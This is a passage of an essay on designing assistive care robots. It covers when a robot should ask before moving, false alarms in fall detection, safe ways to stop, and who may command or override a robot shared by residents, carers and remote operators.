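A person who starts to fall will land before they can answer a question. In free fall, a drop of one metre takes:

√(2 × 1 ÷ 9.81) ≈ 0.45 seconds

A fall from standing takes a little longer, because the body topples before it drops. In *An Initial Passive Phase That Limits the Time to Recover*, Le Goic, Wang and colleagues (2018) suddenly moved a platform under 23 healthy young adults in safety harnesses. They estimate that the body takes about 0.3 seconds to start correcting its path, and that a falling person hits the ground after about 0.7 seconds. Bolli and Asada's *Elderly Bodily Assistance Robot (E-BAR)* cites an average of 0.69 seconds for older people between losing balance and starting to drop. With the drop itself, the total is a little over a second.

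Asking the user is much slower. In *Hybrid Control Strategies for Safe and Adaptive Robot-Assisted Dressing* (Rafiq, James and colleagues, 2025), a robot asked for help with a snagged sleeve, and the person freed it and confirmed this 5.0 seconds after the question, according to the timestamps. (The paper gives the recovery time as 3.02 seconds.) That person was a healthy member of the research group, and many users would need longer. Even the half-second that the Washington feeding arm can run without an all-clear is most of the time a young adult takes to fall.

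### When is asking worth the wait?

A simple rule compares the harm that a question prevents with the harm it causes. Suppose that a robot is about to move, and let:

- p be the chance that the movement is unwanted
- H be the harm if an unwanted movement goes ahead
- q be the share of these errors that asking catches
- c be the cost of asking, such as effort and interruption
- D be the harm from each second of delay
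- t be the number of seconds until the answer

If the robot moves at once, the expected harm is pH. If it asks first, some errors still get through, which leaves (1 − q)pH, and the question adds c + Dt. Asking is therefore better when (1 − q)pH + c + Dt is less than pH, or:

qpH > c + Dt

A feeding arm is about to bring a fork to a woman's mouth. Suppose p = 0.02, H = 100 on an arbitrary scale, q = 0.9 and c = 0.5. Her food can wait, so D = 0. The left side is 0.9 × 0.02 × 100 = 1.8 and the right side is 0.5, so the robot should ask.

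With the same numbers, if each second of delay does 10 points of harm and an answer takes three seconds, the right side becomes 0.5 + 10 × 3 = 30.5, so the robot should act without asking. Asking would be worthwhile only if the answer came within (1.8 − 0.5) ÷ 10 = 0.13 seconds, which is less than half the time the body takes to start correcting a fall.

Unwanted touch is a harm even when it causes no injury, so if H counts only injuries, the robot will ask too rarely. The rule also shares a weakness with the feeding robot that considers how much work a question causes. If answering is so tiring that c rises to 2, the robot stops asking.

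### Nearly every alarm is false

The second calculation assumes that the emergency is real. In practice, a robot must rely on an alarm from its sensors, which may be false. Suppose that a fall detector raises one false alarm a day and that its user falls once in six months (182 days). Even if the detector catches the fall, 182 of its 183 alarms (99.5%) are false.

That raises the chance that the robot's response is unwanted from 0.02 to 0.995. Delay does harm only in the one real fall, so its average harm per alarm is 30 ÷ 183, or about 0.16. The left side of the rule is about 90 and the right side is 0.66, so the robot should now ask. But if it asks during the real fall, the person will be on the floor before they can answer.

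A designer can escape this only by making the automatic response nearly harmless. With these numbers, acting at once does better than asking only if H is below:

0.66 ÷ (0.9 × 0.995) ≈ 0.74

That is less than a hundredth of the harm assumed at the start. A bad fall may well do more than 30 points of harm, but even at 1,000 points the limit on H rises only to about 6.7. A robot that gently locks a support frame might stay within that limit, but one that grabs a person by the arm probably wouldn't.

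One false alarm a day is a fair assumption, though some detectors raise many more. In *Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Using Machine Learning*, a test on real falls, the most promising method caught over 80% of them but raised a false alarm every two hours. A specificity of 95.5% still meant more than five false alarms an hour. *Digital remote monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis*, a review, describes a better home system that detected 92% of falls with 0.65 false alarms a day, which is between four and five a week, although the review gives two or three.

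Falls are also rare, even among people at risk. *Validation of accuracy of SVM-based fall detection system* reports one accidental fall in 214 hours of sensor data from nine care-home residents, each of whom had fallen in the previous year. A detector that gave a false alarm every two hours would have raised about 107 in that time.

Some people fall far more often. *Fall incidents unraveled* follows three frail people who fell 30 times in 17 months, or about once every 52 days each. With one false alarm a day, 52 out of 53 alarms would still be false. Records can also miss falls. In *Real-world feasibility of privacy-preserving, non-wearable AI for real-time fall detection*, a study of people with Parkinson's disease and similar conditions, routine reporting captured only 28.4% of the falls that video confirmed. Someone with one recorded fall in six months may therefore have had three or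 four, but most of their alarms would still be false.

Laboratory results may not show how often a fall detector would raise false alarms in daily use. The detector in *Vision–Floor Sensor Fusion for Non-Wearable Indoor Fall Detection* raised two false alarms in 80 scripted movements, both when someone deliberately lay down fast. Estimating false alarms per day would require knowing how often a user lies down that way at home.

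The robot's mildest response to an alarm is to call someone. This can shorten the time a person spends on the floor, but it comes too late to prevent the fall, which would require a device to hold the person up. In *Fall incidents unraveled*, staff took eight minutes on average to respond to a call. *Digital Healthcare Approaches for Fall Detection and Prediction in Older Adults*, a review of hospital and care-home studies, finds no confirmation that detection systems reduce falls or injuries.

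### Holding someone up

*FallGown* (Coram, Lei and colleagues, 2026) avoids false alarms by using no detector. The device is an inflatable skirt, worn with a climbing harness, that is wide enough at the bottom to resist tipping over. An experimenter put it on and leaned in different directions until they fell. The largest version, 1.4 metres across, prevented 9 of 14 falls by itself and 14 of 15 with a wheeled frame around its base. The one failure with the frame happened when a wheel came off.

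This protection makes walking harder. The team estimates that dragging the skirt across a tiled floor increases the energy needed to walk by 27%, or by 11% with the wheeled frame, but the frame makes doorways harder to get through. A person who puts the skirt on also agrees to its help in advance, but a wearer who can't take it off alone has to wait for a helper, who needs about 27 seconds to remove it.

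*Acceptance of an Adaptive Nursing Assistant Robot for Ambulation Tasks* (Kondaurova, Sharafian and colleagues, 2025) describes ARNA, a wheeled hospital robot that also uses a harness. The patient steers it by pushing a handlebar with a force sensor, while straps connect the patient's body to the robot. The straps can take the patient's weight without software first detecting a fall.

The team asked 58 nursing students to help a simulated patient walk, either without the robot, using a gait belt that the helper grips to steady the patient, or with the robot and either a gait belt or the harness. The students rated the robot above a human assistant for usefulness, assistance and satisfaction, which suggests that future nurses might accept it. But the patient was a trained stand-in, and the ratings don't measure how well the harness would catch a real patient or how it feels to walk strapped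 to a machine.

A robot can also hold the user loosely and tighten its hold only during a fall. *Mobile Robotic Balance Assistant (MRBA)* (Li, Foo and colleagues, 2023) describes a powered wheelchair that follows its user as they walk, attached to their pelvis by two jointed arms. When force sensors detect a fall, brakes lock the arms and the base stops. The mechanism responds in 0.28 seconds. A false alarm interrupts the user's walk, which is a fairly mild annoyance.

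Eight healthy young adults fell on purpose while attached to the MRBA robot. Its software detected about 95% of the falls and raised no false alarms in 48 walks, but the team had tuned the detection threshold for this experiment, and the straight walks were only seven metres long. When the team applied the software to four walks by a woman with a spinal cord injury, it raised a false alarm every time. She had leaned on the robot for support, which is one of its intended uses, and the force sensors registered much higher readings than in healthy walkers.

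A related robot has a more promising detector. *DRBA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes software that looks for a sudden change in force instead of a high force. If a woman leans on the robot with a steady 200 newtons, the change is zero and the brakes stay open. If her knees buckle and the force jumps to 400 newtons, the brakes lock. Therapists can adjust the thresholds for each patient. The team tried DRBA with nine older patients and measured their step length and walking speed, but didn't report how many falls it caught or how often it locked by mistake.

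Bolli and Asada wanted to catch people without a harness, which many older people dislike. Their robot, E-BAR, stands behind the user and reaches around them with a U-shaped fork. Four airbags on the fork inflate within 0.25 seconds and grip the user's hips. Friction then has to hold the user up. With 110 square centimetres of contact on each side, the force available is:

2 × 0.011 m² × 70,000 Pa × 0.51 ≈ 785 newtons

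That is the weight of an 80 kg person. The pressure is about a fiftieth of the level that typically causes bruising, so an unneeded inflation should do little physical harm. However, older skin bruises more easily, and a sudden squeeze could be frightening.

The same calculation gives the airbags no margin for leaks. If the pressure dropped to 50,000 pascals, the contact area would support only about 57 kg. The airbags did leak in the test, and the user slipped down onto the fork.

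E-BAR also has no automatic fall detection yet, so the user must trigger the airbags with a joystick. Pressing a button is good evidence that the user wants help, but a falling person may not press it in time. According to MIT News' *Eldercare robot helps people sit and stand*, an older volunteer tried the robot on household tasks in the laboratory. Ethics restrictions kept older people out of the riskier tests, so nobody has shown that it can catch a frail person who falls by accident.

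### When stopping injures people

Locking a frame can save someone who is falling, but stopping doesn't always help. A person triggers an emergency stop, usually with a button, and it lasts until somebody resets it by hand. The robot's safety system triggers a protective stop. ARNA, for example, has sonar and bump sensors that cut the signals to its motors when a reading passes a limit. By these definitions this is a protective stop, though Kondaurova and colleagues call it an emergency stop.

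Either kind should put the robot in a safe state, meaning one in which it won't harm the person. A factory arm can usually stand still, but a care robot may be holding someone up or gripping part of their body, and the safest response depends on which it is doing.

| Situation | Freeze | Go limp | Retreat | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person half lifted | Leaves them hanging, with pressure on their skin | Drops them | May swing them or drag them off their support | Usually best, if the space below is clear |
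| Arm caught in a sleeve | Keeps the fabric tight | Usually best, if the robot still supports its own weight | May twist the arm | May drag the arm down |
| Fork in the mouth | Leaves it there if the person coughs or has a spasm | May let the fork drop or tilt | Usually best, slowly and in a straight line | Pushes the fork into the tongue or jaw |
| Person falling in a support frame | Usually best | Lets them fall | Takes away the support | Useful once the frame has caught them |

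These entries follow from the mechanics, not from a trial, and they have exceptions. If the woman with the fork in her mouth has clenched her teeth, pulling it out could hurt her, so the arm should stop pulling as soon as it meets resistance. A lifting machine should check for feet, chair legs and pets before it lowers anyone.

The right response can also change within seconds. MRBA should freeze when its user falls, but a user who has fainted shouldn't stay hanging from the hips until someone arrives. The robot could hold the person and then lower them onto its seat, if it can do this without injuring their legs.

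Power cuts make these choices harder, because the robot may be unable to move. E-BAR's lifting mechanism locks wherever it stops, since a load can't push its motor backwards. This keeps the lift from dropping, but a person halfway out of the bath would be stuck there. A machine that lifts people should therefore keep enough battery power for one slow descent, or have a release that a carer can work by hand.

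A sudden stop can also be upsetting. *User requirements for an emotion-intelligent autonomous care robot in long-term care* (Harmsen, Adam and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with care staff, relatives and people with dementia or intellectual disabilities about a proposed companion robot. Staff wanted an emergency shut-off, but those in dementia care warned that an immediate shutdown could confuse residents and suggested that the robot announce it was going to sleep. That works for a companion robot, but a robot that is hurting someone should stop first and explain afterwards.

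### Stop first, then ask

Stopping can also give a person time to answer. If a sleeve catches on a man's thumb and the robot keeps pulling, every second makes things worse. If the robot stops pulling and lets the fabric go slack, D falls almost to zero and the robot has time to ask.

Rafiq and colleagues built a dressing robot that pulls a jacket sleeve up the left arm while a sensor measures the force. The software treats up to 15 newtons as normal and 15 to 35 as a possible snag. Above 35 newtons (about the weight of 3.6 kg), it pauses the robot and sends a request for help through a chatbot. The user can free the sleeve by hand, let the robot try, or end the task.

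In the logged exchange, the robot paused about five milliseconds after the force passed 35 newtons. About 0.4 seconds later, it switched to a mode in which the arm gives way when pushed, and the question appeared. By the time the user had fixed the snag and the robot was ready to continue, the force had fallen to 1.8 newtons.

The team caused snags on purpose and compared two ways of dealing with them.

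| | User helps | Robot tries alone |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 12 | 9 |
| Snags above 35 newtons | 31 | 23 |
| Snags resolved | 25 (81%) | 20 (87%) |
| Average time for those resolved | 6.98 seconds | 7.42 seconds |
| Snags that ended the task | 6, at the user's request | 3, after failed attempts |

Rafiq and colleagues conclude that difficult snags need the user's help. Their results don't establish this, because the robot resolved a slightly larger share of snags alone than with help, and the snags may have differed between the two sets of trials. Asking the user added no noticeable time in these trials. In three further trials without these protections, the force reached 40 to 60 newtons, and the participant had to press the emergency stop each time.

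Only two people took part, both healthy, and they communicated with the robot in text. Someone who needs help with a sleeve may find typing difficult, and the team plans to add speech. A large button for each answer might work better for someone in pain.

The robot could also have asked sooner. In the logged snag, the force passed 35 newtons 7.6 seconds after it passed 15, and the later exchange took only five seconds. Asking at 15 newtons might have prevented the hard pull. But 44 of the 75 snags in the trials with user help never reached 35 newtons, so asking every time would have meant 75 questions instead of 31. Slowing down at 15 newtons without asking would be a good compromise.

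If the user reports pain, the robot pauses and offers to continue more gently or stop. It slows down further on request, and if it can't go any slower, it ends the task. In three trials of this feature, the robot reached that limit and ended the task twice, and finished putting the jacket on once. For severe pain, the chatbot has a message that it will stop the task and call for assistance.

When the robot calls for help, the person who responds may be minutes away, so the robot has to leave the user in a condition they can tolerate until help arrives. A man with one arm in a jacket can probably wait if the fabric is loose. The robot should let go of the jacket before it withdraws its arm, because otherwise it could drag his elbow.

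### Agreeing before the emergency

A person can also pre-authorise a response by agreeing in advance that the robot may take a particular action in a particular situation without asking. Walking in DRBA comes close to this. The patient puts on its belt, practises with a therapist and has the thresholds adjusted to their needs. The brakes can then lock during a fall without further confirmation.

A useful agreement has to be specific. A man who uses a walking robot might agree to let it lock its frame if his weight suddenly drops onto it, and call his daughter if he hasn't released the frame within a minute. He hasn't agreed to let it lift him back onto his feet. Once he is safely in the frame or on the floor, a few more seconds usually matter much less, so the robot can ask before it does anything else. Asking matters because he may have broken his hip, and lifting him could make the injury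 worse.

He should also try the response before he agrees to it, because a written description can't show him how it feels when the frame locks and grips his pelvis mid-step. A few practice stops might also make a real one less frightening. He also needs to know how often the frame is likely to lock by mistake, since agreeing to a catch twice a year doesn't mean he has agreed to one every day.

Prior agreement makes the robot's response more likely to be welcome during a real fall, but it doesn't make the detector more accurate. Almost all of the alarms will still be false, so the action has to be mild even if the person has agreed to it. A woman could reasonably let a feeding arm withdraw its fork and call for help whenever she seems to be choking. Letting it thump her on the back would be far riskier, because an ordinary cough might set it off.

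The agreement should also be easy to change. Someone who has a stroke after choosing the settings may lean on the frame differently, which could cause more false alarms, or may find the grip painful. A review after any major change in health seems sensible, along with a simple way to switch the response off between reviews.

### Free to stop, harder to start

For most movements, a robot should need permission to start but not to stop. It should stop at any plausible sign of trouble, such as a shout, a sudden pull or a press of the button, without asking whether the person meant it. It should start again only after a clear yes. If an unwanted stop counts as 0.5 points of harm and an unwanted movement as 100, as in the feeding example, 200 mistaken stops do as much harm as one unwanted movement.

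DRBA follows this pattern. Its brakes lock automatically, and the user presses a button to release them. The dressing robot follows it only when the user helps with a snag, after which it waits for confirmation before continuing. When it frees the sleeve alone, it continues without asking. It would be better to ask first, since by then waiting does little harm.

A robot that is holding someone's weight is an exception, because after it stops it still has to get the person down. Lowering them is a new movement, but if the robot has to wait for a yes, a person who has fainted will stay in the air. A veto window suits this case. The robot could hold still, announce that it will lower the person in ten seconds, and then do so slowly unless someone objects.

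Another exception applies when someone presses the stop button while E-BAR's airbags are holding up a person they have caught. The robot should stop driving and lifting but keep the airbags inflated. Deflating them could drop the person, so it should require a separate, deliberate command.

Free stopping also causes problems for people who trigger it by accident. As with a hold-to-run control, a strong tremor could repeatedly stop a man's feeding arm, and he or his carer may then be tempted to disable the stop. Harmsen and colleagues heard a similar concern from dementia staff, who expected agitated residents to press buttons impulsively and suggested a way to deactivate the controls remotely. That may be reasonable for a companion robot, but if a robot touches people, it is safer to leave the stop working and make restarting quick, so that a mistaken press delays the man's meal by two seconds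 rather than leaving it to go cold.

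## Who can command and stop the robot when several people share it?

An override is the power to halt or replace a command given by another person or by the robot. Up to six parties may hold one for the same care robot. For example, staff who can switch off a resident's stop button from another room can overrule her without seeing what she was trying to stop.

| Who or what can override | What they can observe | How fast they can act | Whose interests they serve |
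|---|---|---|---|
| The user | Pain, pressure and fear, but not always the robot's path | Under a second, with a working switch in reach | Their own |
| A family member | The user's habits and moods, when they are together | Seconds if in the room, otherwise minutes or hours | Mostly the user's, but also their own need for rest |
| A paid carer | The user's face, posture and care plan | Seconds at the bedside, minutes if busy with someone else | The user's, other residents' and the employer's |
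| A remote operator | Whatever the cameras and microphones pick up | About a second, while the connection works | The employer's, and the user's as a customer |
| The manufacturer | Fault reports and software records, rarely the room | At once with a remote shutdown, days with an update | The company's, and those of all its customers |
| The safety system | Force, speed and position | Milliseconds | Nobody's directly, since it enforces limits that engineers chose |

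Only the user can feel what the robot is doing, but somebody else may hold the stop button, as the experimenter did when the robot Cody wiped students' forearms. Relatives may want control too. *Designing for Caregiving* (Stegner and Mutlu, 2022) describes an earlier trial of Hector, a home robot for older people with cognitive impairments. The users enjoyed the robot and found it useful, but family members wanted to set it up and control it.

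Remote operators can easily miss what happens in the resident's room. In *Situated Participatory Design* (Stegner, Senft and Mutlu, 2023), two researchers controlled a Stretch robot from outside the resident's room during tests in a senior living facility. They added three cameras because the robot's own wasn't good enough, and they listened through the door because its microphone didn't reliably pick up what residents said. An operator in another city couldn't have listened through the door, and might not have heard a resident say "stop".

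Distance also adds delay. Suppose the video takes 0.2 seconds to arrive, the operator takes 0.5 seconds to react and the stop command takes 0.1 seconds to get back. A fork approaching at 12 centimetres a second would travel almost 10 centimetres before it began to slow down.

A manufacturer that discovers a dangerous fault may want to halt every robot it has sold. Halting them instantly could leave some users halfway out of bed. A remote shutdown should therefore block new movements but let each robot reach a safe state before it stops.

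### She says stand, the nurse says wait

Suppose a care home has a robot that helps people out of their chairs. A resident who needs the toilet tells it to help her stand, but a nurse tells it to wait because the resident was dizzy an hour ago.

The designer could permanently rank one person's commands above the other's. If the nurse ranks first, the robot waits, and the resident may not reach the toilet in time. If the resident ranks first, the robot lifts her despite what the nurse knows about her dizziness. A fixed ranking settles the conflict quickly, but it takes no account of anyone's reasons. And if the commands are reversed, so that the nurse says "stand" and the resident says "wait", a robot that puts the nurse first will lift someone who has just refused.

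Ranking the commands would be better than ranking the people. If "wait" always overrides "stand", either the nurse or the resident can prevent the lift, even if the other wants it. The nurse could still use this rule to keep the resident in her chair all afternoon, and whether that would be justified depends on more than the robot's design.

Another option is to let one person control the robot at a time, with an explicit handover. The nurse has just used her tablet to bring the robot to the chair, so she has control. When the resident presses "stand", the robot doesn't move, and the resident's handset shows that the nurse has control. The resident asks for control. The nurse checks the resident's blood pressure, finds it normal and offers to hand over, and the resident accepts. Because the resident has to accept, neither of them can wrongly assume that the other has control.

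According to Hello Robot, only one browser at a time can connect to the Stretch's web control interface. This prevents two people from steering the arm in different directions, but it doesn't determine who should steer.

A nurse might also leave for another room while her tablet still controls the robot. The robot could return control to the resident after two minutes without a command, though it shouldn't do this in the middle of a lift. Everyone has to be able to stop the robot, including people who don't have control at the time.

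With two-person approval, the robot helps the resident stand only if she and the nurse both say yes. Here the nurse says no, so the robot waits. This scheme gives good protection against false yeses. If the robot wrongly registers a yes from each person 1% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, it will register two false yeses only once in 10,000 times. But if it misses 5% of each person's real answers, the chance that it misses at least one of the two is:

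1 − 0.95² ≈ 10%

A bigger problem is that the nurse may not be there to answer. Staff in the falls study took an average of eight minutes to answer a call, which is a long time for someone who needs the toilet. Two-person approval seems reasonable for starting a risky lift, but requiring it to stop the lift or to lower someone already in the air would be dangerous.

Under the last scheme, anyone can stop the robot, but only some people can clear the stop. Suppose the nurse presses the button while the robot is raising the resident. The robot stops lifting and, if the chair is still beneath her, lowers her back onto it. The resident can't start it again until the nurse clears the stop.

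Restricting who can clear a stop makes sense if a visitor pressed the button and left, because staff can check that nothing is wrong. It's more troubling if the resident pressed it, since a nurse could clear the stop and continue a lift the resident had just refused. Clearing a stop should therefore only make the robot ready to move, and the robot should still need new confirmation from the resident before it touches her.

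A stop button that anyone can press also lets anyone withhold the robot's help. A son who thinks his mother should stay in bed could press it every time she tries to get up. If the robot recorded who pressed the button, staff could at least notice the pattern.

A care home could combine these schemes by letting anyone stop the robot, letting one person at a time steer it, and requiring both the resident and a member of staff to approve the riskiest lifts. The safety system would enforce its force limits no matter who was steering.

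### Who carers think should decide

In a 2022 study of seven carers at one facility in the American Midwest, Stegner and Mutlu observed five at work and interviewed five, including three they had observed. All but one of those who discussed commanding a robot wanted it to follow a hierarchy of authority. One suggested that a nurse manager should set its priorities, while carers could interrupt it when something urgent came up. Another expected to stop the robot if it malfunctioned and show it how to do the task correctly.

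The carers didn't want to exclude residents, and one expected them to tell the robot what to do. But another carer recalled a resident who had said, "I want somebody to kill me", and pointed out that a robot would have to refuse some requests. Help from staff could also matter in less extreme cases, and one carer thought they should check the robot's meals against each resident's diet.

Stegner and Mutlu propose that the robot check with a carer when a resident asks for something outside the prescribed care. If a resident with diabetes asks for sweets, for example, the robot would tell her that it has to ask a carer first. It could also ask the carer how to handle similar requests in future.

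Sending the robot's questions to carers would keep it from making medical decisions, but it would also interrupt the carers more. The researchers observed that carers in assisted living often had to leave one resident in the middle of a task to help another, which left residents waiting, and the robot's questions could make this worse. The rule is also harder on residents who can't move around, because they would need permission to have the robot fetch a sweet that other residents could walk over and take.

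Stegner and Mutlu report that the human carers often asked residents for permission ("I'm gonna straighten you out, okay?"), even when the resident couldn't opt out of the task. People may find that polite from a carer they know, but a robot that asks a question and then ignores the answer would teach its users that its confirmation gates don't work. If the robot is going to move anyway, it would be more honest to announce the movement than to ask.

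The 2023 study, at a facility of the same size in the same region, involved nine residents aged 77 to 94 and three carers. Residents chose tasks for the Stretch, such as bringing mail or ice, and tried them out in their own rooms. The researchers then showed the designs to the carers. All three thought residents should be able to make requests but also wanted some supervision over the robot.

One of the three was uneasy about this and called it an "ethical question" how to "preserve people's dignity and their ability to make choices" while also doing what was safest. Stegner and colleagues note that care staff haven't settled this question in their ordinary work, so they can't give robot designers the answer.

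These interviews are good evidence that some carers expect to have the final say, but very few people were interviewed. The carers in the first study had no experience with robots, and the robot in the second only fetched and carried things. The researchers asked the carers about oversight but report no answers from residents, who might well have ranked themselves higher.

Some residents wanted the robot to knock at their front door and wait for an answer, while others were happy for it to come straight in. One person became so distressed by the robot's presence that they left the study. A care home could let staff schedule the robot's visits but let each resident refuse it entry.

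### How much does it matter who the other person is?

*Preserving Sense of Agency* surveyed 21 adults aged 18 to 34, who watched a video of a Stretch robot and read descriptions of four versions of it. The user drove one version by remote control and taught another by demonstration. The third ran on the manufacturer's software, and a professional operator drove the fourth from elsewhere. For each version, participants answered six questions, on a scale from 1 to 5, about how much control, predictability, responsibility and so on they would feel.

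The researchers fitted a statistical model to the average ratings:

rating = 3.365 − 0.865A − 1.996T + 0.980AT + 1.250R

A is 1 if the robot acts autonomously and 0 if someone drives it. T is 1 if a third party (the manufacturer or operator) programs or drives it. R is 1 if the participant trusts that third party. The term with both A and T applies only when a third party has programmed an autonomous robot.

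| Version of the robot | Calculation | Predicted rating |
|---|---|---|
| The user drives it | 3.365 | 3.4 |
| The user teaches it, then it acts by itself | 3.365 − 0.865 | 2.5 |
| It runs on the manufacturer's software | 3.365 − 0.865 − 1.996 + 0.980 | 1.5 |
| A professional operator drives it | 3.365 − 1.996 | 1.4 |
| A trusted professional operator drives it | 3.365 − 1.996 + 1.250 | 2.6 |

The researchers conclude that involving a third party reduces the sense of agency more than autonomy does (1.996 versus 0.865). That comparison is fair for a robot that somebody drives. For a robot that acts by itself, however, the difference between the user's own teaching and the manufacturer's software is only 1.996 − 0.980 = 1.016, which is close to the effect of autonomy. When a third party is involved, the user's sense of agency is almost the same whether the robot runs on software or a stranger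 drives it.

Trust offsets more than half of the loss from having a professional operator, but the estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.368 and a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5 to 2.0. The researchers also identified trust from what participants chose to write, so anyone who trusted the operator but didn't mention it would have been counted as not trusting them.

The descriptions may have made the operator seem more intrusive than necessary. Participants read that the operator could log in whenever the robot was on, without the user's approval. The robot that learned from demonstrations came with a controller that let the user take over at any time. Some of that robot's advantage may have come from the controller rather than from the way it learned.

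Preferences also depended on the task. For watering plants and fetching mail, people mostly chose one of the two autonomous robots. For fetching medicine or making a snack for a child with allergies, they ranked the robot they could drive themselves first and the manufacturer's autonomous robot last. For feeding a dog or playing a board game with a sick mother, people were divided over the operator. One participant compared the arrangement to hiring a pet sitter. Everyone who said they distrusted third parties preferred the robot they had taught.

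The survey can't show how people who depend on care robots would feel. All 21 participants were young, 18 were women, nobody used a robot, and none of the tasks involved touching the user's body. The "third party" was always a company or a paid stranger, never a daughter or a familiar nurse. Some participants doubted that they could drive the robot well, which would be a much bigger concern for someone who can move only their head.

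### A stranger in the living room

Remote operation is already part of at least one consumer robot, the humanoid NEO. The Norwegian-American company 1X began taking orders for it in October 2025. 1X sells NEO for household chores, not for lifting or washing people, but a care robot that relied on remote operators would raise the same questions about control.

When The Wall Street Journal tested NEO in 2025, every task needed a remote operator, according to DroneXL (2025). In July 2026, Mielnik's *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (2026) reported that the first robots were due in American homes at the end of the year, with operators controlling them at first. In October, Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) still described NEO as working under an operator in a virtual-reality headset.

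Both 1X employees and owners can control the NEO robot remotely. As of October 2025, 1X's product page, *NEO*, described an "Expert Mode" in which an employee supervises the robot at scheduled times during tasks it hasn't learned. Owners can also drive it from anywhere in the world with the app and a headset.

NEO's owner chooses when Expert Mode can run and which tasks the remote operators may do, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot 'NEO' Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. The owner must also approve each connection, according to Robots in Life's product listing, *1X NEO by 1X Technologies*. 1X has said that operators will see people blurred and must stay out of areas the owner has marked off limits, Particle.news reports in *1X Opens Preorders for NEO Home Robot as Teleoperation Raises Privacy Questions*.

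These protections are useful for a robot that does the laundry, but they would need to change for one that touches people, partly because the owner may not be the person in the room. A man could buy the robot for his mother and approve a session from his office, and a stranger would be operating a machine in her bedroom without having asked her. For physical care, the person the robot will touch should approve the session and be able to end it.

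Blurring the picture also protects privacy but makes care less safe, because an operator who can't see a woman's face clearly may not notice that she is in pain. A care service could let her choose between a clear picture and a blurred one, but it should probably not offer tasks like feeding with the blurred one.

Owners can refuse a remote-control session, but they then lose most of the robot's help if it can't do much without an operator. Particle.news reports that early buyers have to accept remote control as a condition of purchase. Someone who relied on such a robot to get dressed would find it hard to refuse the operator.

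1X's product page lists a voice interface, a phone app and lights around the robot's ears that show its status, such as battery level and attention, but it mentions no stop control. A spoken "stop" might work, though not for someone who is choking. On a care robot, the lights should also show whether a person is operating it, because the user needs to know who she is talking to.

### The button on the robot's head

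Hello Robot documents the stop on its Stretch 4 more clearly. Its safety guide describes an illuminated "runstop" button on the robot's head that pauses the joints. The company also warns users to be ready for a failed control board, unexpected software behaviour or a dead battery in the controller.

A stop button on the robot's head is convenient for someone standing next to it. An earlier model of the Stretch robot was 141 cm tall, and a person lying in bed or strapped into a wheelchair could hardly reach that high. That person needs a second stop control that they can operate from where they are.

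According to Hello Robot's overview of the robot, the physical runstop button cuts power to all the motors, and a program on the robot can also toggle this function. An engineer could use this to connect a switch that a paralysed user can press. But if "toggle" means that software can clear a stop as well as trigger it, someone at a computer could restart a robot that the person beside it has just stopped. An emergency stop is supposed to need a reset by hand, so a care robot should have at least one stop that no software can clear.

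An operator can drive the Stretch over a home network or the internet while watching through its cameras, according to Hello Robot's *Demo*. User sign-in is part of an optional online service. This suggests that, with the basic version, anyone on the home network with the right address might be able to take control. A family should check this before letting guests use the Wi-Fi.

A robot's remote operator can also be its user. Henry Evans, who steers a mouse pointer with his head, learned to use a web app to control a Stretch robot a few feet away in his home.

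The New Hampshire couple with a Stretch 4 also appear in ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026). Their robot follows a programmed care protocol, which hangs on the wall. The robot asks Brian Marquis whether he wants to exercise now and tells him to answer yes or no, so he can refuse the session. Other prompts, such as a reminder to wash after he enters the bathroom, need no request from him.

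O'Brien describes the robot as "piloted" by a university laboratory, which could mean the laboratory is testing it or its staff sometimes drive it. O'Brien doesn't say in the story who can take control remotely or how the couple can stop the robot. Brenda Marquis now leaves her husband at home with the robot while she goes shopping. This seems reasonable for a machine that mostly gives reminders to a man who can stand up and walk away. If it fed or lifted him, the family would need to know who was watching and whether he could stop it himself.

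### When the connection or the company fails

NEO's basic functions run on its own computer, but a remote operator needs an internet connection to help with complicated tasks, according to the Robots in Life listing. Neither that listing nor 1X's product page explains what the robot does if the connection fails while an operator is moving its arm.

A care robot could stop when it loses its connection, as it would if someone released a hold-to-run control. If it was supporting someone's weight, it would need enough onboard software to lower them safely. When the connection returns, it should wait for a new confirmation before moving, as after any other fault.

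A household with a Stretch depends less on the internet, because the web control interface can run over the home network. The interface could keep working after an internet failure, and perhaps even if Hello Robot closed, as long as someone could maintain the robot. But Hello Robot's *Stretch 4 Hardware Guide* describes the robot as a research product for experienced users, so many families would need outside help.

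If 1X closed, Expert Mode would presumably end, because it relies on the company's staff. Owners would still have whatever the robot could do by itself, but subscribers might lose the robot.

A user can also lose a robot because a study ends. Evans's Stretch came to his home through a research grant, and by the end he was using it to scratch his own head and feed himself, according to Storied's *Home is where the robot is*. People who may come to rely on a robot in this way should know before it arrives who can take it away, how much notice they will get and who will help them afterwards.

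## When may the person's own decision be overruled?

A nurse may be able to stop a resident's robot from another room, but it's a separate question whether she should. Consider three cases:

- A man of 82 with a clear mind wants his walking robot to take him into the garden every morning. He has fallen twice this year, and his carers want him to stay in his chair.
- A woman with dementia says no when a washing robot reaches for her arm, and pulls the arm away.
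- A man with paralysis tells the robot arm on his wheelchair to swing back to the table while a visitor's head is in its path.

People who think about care tend towards one of three positions, which give different answers.

| | The user always decides | Others may overrule in a few situations | Safety comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The walk | The robot helps him | The robot helps him once he knows the risk | He stays in his chair |
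| The wash | Nobody washes her | Nobody washes her unless she can't make this decision and would otherwise come to real harm | The robot washes her |
| The visitor | The arm swings | The arm stops | The arm stops |

Keeping the first man in his chair would be paternalism, which means interfering with someone's choice, against their will, for their own good. Stopping the arm in the third case would not be paternalism, because it protects somebody else.

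### The case for the user's final say

The simplest argument against overruling a person's decision is that people have a right to decide who or what touches them. *When Exceptions are the Norm* (Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz, 2019) takes its account of consent from the law of intentional torts, which covers wrongs such as battery. Under that law, whether contact is lawful can depend on consent. If a robot used identical movements to wipe a willing woman and a struggling one, it would wrong only the woman who struggled.

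People also take risks for their own reasons. Few would stop a healthy 50-year-old man from climbing a mountain, and a morning in the garden may matter more to the 82-year-old man than the summit does to the climber. Staying in the chair is also risky, because his legs will weaken.

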